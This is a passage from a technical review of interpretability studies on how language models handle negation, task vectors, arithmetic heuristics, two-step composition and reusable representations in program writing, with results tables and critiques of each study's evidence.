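The third step uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final operation to a vector from the middle of the model to produce scores for possible next words. The researchers listed the ten words whose scores attention raised most at each of layers 10 to 18, and used another language model to check whether any of them fitted "not Y". At least one did in more than 80 per cent of examples. In more than 30 per cent of examples, at least one of the words whose scores attention lowered most was related to Y.

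They conclude from this difference that construction plays the larger part. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", and each example had up to 90 words that could match. The evidence for the fourth step is even weaker, because the researchers examined features by hand in only about 20 examples and could interpret some of those features in eight of the examples.

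Construction is also compatible with memorising. To get from "not a gas" to "solid", a model must know the other states of matter, just as a model that computes INFER must know that flowers are plants. The model could apply one general operation for "not" to this knowledge or have stored an opposite for each familiar category. Testing it on invented categories, with their members listed in the prompt, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

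### Weakening the answer and promoting a favourite

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models do not follow the simple procedure that a negated question seems to call for. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", that procedure would be to find the capital, rule it out and name another city. They took questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, negated each with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and checked whether a model changed the answers it had got right before the negation.

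| Model | Answer changed under negation (%) | New answer of the right type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

When a model changed its answer, it usually replaced a city with another city or a person with another person. But it often repeated the answer that the question excluded. Some of these repetitions may not be failures to understand "not". People seldom ask such questions, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be odd.

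The internal evidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 12B, with further results from three other open models. In the middle layers, negation changed the vector at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. This direction therefore seems to mark the question as negated without specifying a replacement answer.

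Three kinds of component respond to the signal. Some attention heads draw less information from words such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others draw more from words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category. Certain neurons promote particular members of the category, such as Paris. These neurons tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answer differs, so they don't select a replacement based on what the question rules out.

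The researchers also used DAS to learn one set of directions for the answer's category and another for the preference among that category's members. Negation left the category representation largely unchanged. Within each category, it shifted the preference representation in a similar direction, towards the answer the model gave most often under negation.

Suppose negation subtracts three points from the original answer and adds three to the favourite, which is Paris:

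| Question | Original answer | Main alternative | Answer under negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, moderate confidence | Madrid: 10 − 3 = 7 | Paris: 6 + 3 = 9 | Paris |
| Spain, high confidence | Madrid: 14 − 3 = 11 | Paris: 6 + 3 = 9 | Madrid |
| France | Paris: 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 | Rome: 6 | Paris |

This mechanism predicts failures where the model is most confident of the original answer and where it already ranks that answer first. Yoon and colleagues found both patterns. A model that ruled out the original answer should show neither, since higher confidence in the capital makes it easier to exclude. The first pattern could also arise if models were more likely to treat "not" as a mistake when they were confident of the answer, but that doesn't readily explain the second.

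The mechanism was active but weaker when Gemma failed. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when it repeated the answer. Doubling the neurons' response to negation changed the answer in about 41 per cent of failures. Removing what the selected heads drew from words such as "Spain" changed it in only 5 per cent, and doing both was hardly better than doubling the neurons' response alone. More than half of the failures remained, so the identified components don't fully explain them.

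The researchers then trained Gemma to do better, and the results show that a behavioural score can hide the mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised the share of changed answers from 58 to 97 per cent on the benchmark used for training, and every new answer was of the right type. But the model had learned to rely on a favourite answer in each category, giving it to about 92 per cent of the questions, compared with 9 per cent before. When the favourite was itself the excluded answer, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent.

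A different training objective, which required a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer, also reached 97 per cent but kept the answers varied. On the five other benchmarks, it raised the share of changed answers from 47 to 85 per cent. This supports the diagnosis, although the method may have worked for another reason.

Zhou and colleagues attribute wrong answers to late heads, which is compatible with the weak correction in Gemma because in both explanations the support for the original answer outweighs the effect of "not". Doan and colleagues found a polarity comparison in a task that supplies the relevant statements and offers three fixed answers, so their result conflicts with neither explanation.

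GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are closed models, so Yoon and colleagues could test only their answers. Similar rates of repetition don't establish a similar cause. All the studies of pretrained language models' internals discussed here use open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, so they don't settle what the strongest closed models do.

### Vectors that trigger a task

Some models can find the word that expresses negation and mark the words it affects, at least in certain formats. Yanaka and Yamamoto asked whether GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B have a compact internal representation of each task. They looked for function vectors, which summarise what a model has picked up from a few worked examples. To make one and test it, they proceeded as follows:

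1. Give the model prompts with ten worked examples of the task.
2. Find the attention heads that most affect its success.
3. Average each head's output at the end of the prompt, and add the averages together.
4. Give the model a new sentence with no examples, and add the resulting vector to one of its layers.

If the model now performs the task, the vector has supplied what the examples would have. The researchers also tried a variant called a task vector, which replaces the whole vector at the end of the new prompt with one from a prompt that contains examples. They tested only sentences that the model had handled correctly when given ten examples, so a perfect vector would score 100 per cent.

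The best scores for finding the negation word were about 90 per cent in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3. Those for scope ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model and the output format. The researchers suggest that the vectors may be poor at triggering answers several words long, or that the models may handle the concept of scope poorly. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors had little effect on GPT-J even when it had to name only the last word in the scope.

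Success with negation words does not require systematicity. The sentences contained only "not", "no" and "n't", so a model could find the right word from a list of three. With ten examples, GPT-J scored 62.0 per cent and Qwen3 64.3, no better than a simple baseline at 64.7. The vector may just trigger copying of a familiar word.

The failure with scope is also ambiguous. With examples to follow, Qwen3 copied out the scope correctly much more often than the baseline, which scored 55.7 per cent, so it had some way of doing the task. A single vector at the end of the prompt may not capture how it did so. Recognising scope depends on the structure of each sentence, and the model might do this in the vectors above the sentence's own words.

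### Right answers from many narrow rules

A model can be highly accurate even when its internal structure is surprisingly poor. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but its implicit map of the city contained impossible roads. It could handle ordinary journeys without a coherent map. When the researchers forced it to take a detour, however, the share of valid routes fell sharply.

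Arithmetic may be a similar case. In Nikankin and colleagues' example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a result's remainder after division, or to whether an operand is even. If the active neurons favoured numbers from 150 to 180, numbers that end in 8, and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 would meet all three conditions, although each condition alone fits many numbers.

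The researchers first isolated a part of the model that accounted for 96 per cent of its performance on simple arithmetic. Within that part, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answers, and 91 per cent of these neurons fitted at least one type of rule. The criterion was fairly generous, since a neuron fitted a rule if the rule covered 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most.

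Disabling neurons gave causal evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. Disabling neurons from several applicable types at once lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training tested.

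Llama's errors also fit this account. The problems it got wrong had, if anything, more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined effect in favour of the correct answer was slightly weaker. There is no reason to expect a digit-by-digit algorithm to fail in this way.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same models have more structure than a collection of rules. The researchers looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, then applied interchange interventions to each group. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, swapping the units group should give 573, with the base's first two digits and the source's last digit.

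In Llama 3 8B, the predicted number became the model's answer in 51 per cent of swaps for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The probability of answers with the wrong combination of digits usually rose much less. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the success rates for addition were only 15 to 33.5 per cent. The groups of neurons are also very large, averaging about 60 per cent of those available per layer. The main experiments avoided carrying, where the digits affect one another.

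The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different scales. A rule such as "the answer ends in 8" concerns only the units digit, so many such rules together would behave like a units group. The swaps add evidence that the rules are organised by digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) also lists evidence for other algorithms, including a method based on Fourier transforms that small transformers learned when trained only on clock arithmetic. A network trained on one kind of problem may learn an algorithm that a general language model doesn't.

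*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies DAS and behavioural models to another numerical task. It concludes that these methods don't single out one algorithm, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

A collection of rules can still work across different kinds of input. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and tended to follow the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of addition and subtraction errors.

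They conclude that such failures come from shared neurons activating incorrectly, not from separate mechanisms for each format. The overlap supports shared neurons, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they appear. The copied activations came from layers where the model was already working out the answer, and both versions of the problem had the same answer, so the swap may have supplied that answer instead of repairing the calculation.

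### Composing in steps or going straight to the answer

Some questions have an intermediate result that a model may or may not compute. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. For "bogus", the intermediate result is "authentic" and the answer is "auténtico". In other tasks, models had to give the birth year of a film's director, or add 100 to a number and double the result.

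Even on examples where it could do both steps separately, Llama 3 failed on the whole task 72 per cent of the time with 1 billion parameters and 39 per cent with 405 billion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 18 per cent of these examples, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. Because o4-mini is closed, the researchers could not determine what caused the improvement.

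Part of this gap may come from the prompt format. The prompts gave ten examples without saying what the task was, so a model could fail by guessing the wrong task. With an added instruction, the gap narrowed faster as models grew, but it did not disappear.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 3B to see how it reached its correct answers. In the antonym task, the antonym usually appeared in the middle layers before its translation did, but in the film task, the director almost never appeared. Across all tasks, 82 per cent of examples had either a strong sign of the intermediate result or almost none, which suggests two distinct ways of answering. The model was only slightly more accurate on average in tasks with stronger signs of an intermediate result (*r*² = 0.22), so accuracy is a poor guide to the mechanism.

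Failing to find an intermediate result with the logit lens is weaker evidence than finding one, because the lens can miss information that a model stores in some other form. As a check, the researchers intervened on the model. They took a vector from the middle of a run in which the model was translating one word's antonym into German, and inserted it into a run in which the model was translating another word's antonym into Spanish. If the vector holds the first word's antonym, the model should become more likely to give that antonym in Spanish. It did, and a vector holding only the finished German answer would not explain this. The German answer also became more likely, so the vector carried something besides the antonym. For two tasks about products and the companies that make them, similar interventions had larger effects on examples where the logit lens showed the intermediate result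 than where it did not.

Whether a model composes two steps or goes directly to the answer seems to depend on how it represents the inputs and answers. For each task, the researchers tested whether adding one fixed vector to the representation of any input would bring it close to the representation of the correct answer. The better this worked, the less sign there was of an intermediate result (*r*² = 0.65). A model may treat a familiar two-step relation as a single step and compose only when it has no such shortcut.

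This complicates the contrast between algorithms and shortcuts. Going directly from a film to a year may be efficient for well-known films, but it should fail for a new film whose director the model knows. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the step-by-step mechanism to generalise better but did not test this.

### Reusable parts in program writing

Program writing offers stronger evidence that large models reuse parts. A program that adds up the digits of a number can be in Python or Java, and can use a loop or call itself repeatedly. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, asked whether models represent the function, the programming language and the strategy separately. If so, a model's internal state *Z* should be roughly a sum:

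*Z* ≈ *Z*₀ + *Z*(function) + *Z*(language) + *Z*(strategy)

where *Z*₀ is common to all tasks. Subtracting the state for "add the digits, in Java" from the state for "multiply the digits, in Java" should then cancel everything except the difference between the two functions. Adding that difference to a state for "add the digits, in Python" should make the model write a Python program that multiplies them.

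To create a place to make this change, the researchers ended every prompt with the same closing words. They let each model read the whole prompt, then blocked its access to the task description, so it could use only what it had stored in its activations at those words. Of the 26 models, those best at programming could often still write correct code.

In three of these models and a recurrent network, the researchers changed the function using differences calculated only from other programming languages. They also added both a function and a language to prompts that specified neither. The programs had to run, pass six tests and be in the intended language. These changes generally worked nearly as well as changes calculated from the same language, although combining function, language and strategy was much harder. The same interventions failed in Pythia 6.9B, which had little training on code.

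If the models stored a separate entry for each pairing of function and language, we would not expect this transfer. But the researchers used only four functions, all of which the models could already program, so the stored state might act as a label that later layers use to retrieve a familiar Python program for "multiply the digits". Two further experiments make that less likely. In one, the models read a single program, in some cases for an arbitrary sequence of steps with no common name. The researchers then transplanted the stored state into a prompt for a program in another language, and the models often wrote a correct one. In the other, they fine-tuned models on one invented algorithm in Python, and the models could then write it in several languages that the fine-tuning had not included, so the combination of algorithm and language was certainly new.

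The strategy and the programming language are only partly separated. Moving the strategy "use a loop" from Haskell to Java produced a correct Java program in a style closer to Haskell's, so the state for the strategy also contained some information about the original language.

Christensen and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by one of three functions and written in one of eight "languages". Some models had access to only the last eight tokens, while others had access to the whole sequence. Both kinds predicted the next token almost perfectly and equally well. But adding a function and a language to the stored state worked in 99 per cent of trials with the eight-token models and in 9 per cent with the whole-sequence models.

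This is probably because a model with a short attention window must carry information forward, whereas a model that can attend to the whole context can retrieve it when needed. Once the researchers blocked access to the correct description in the prompt, the full-context model succeeded in only 8 per cent of trials. It had stored little in its representations at the closing tokens. Because it may have had equally reusable representations elsewhere, its systematic predictions are not a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn.
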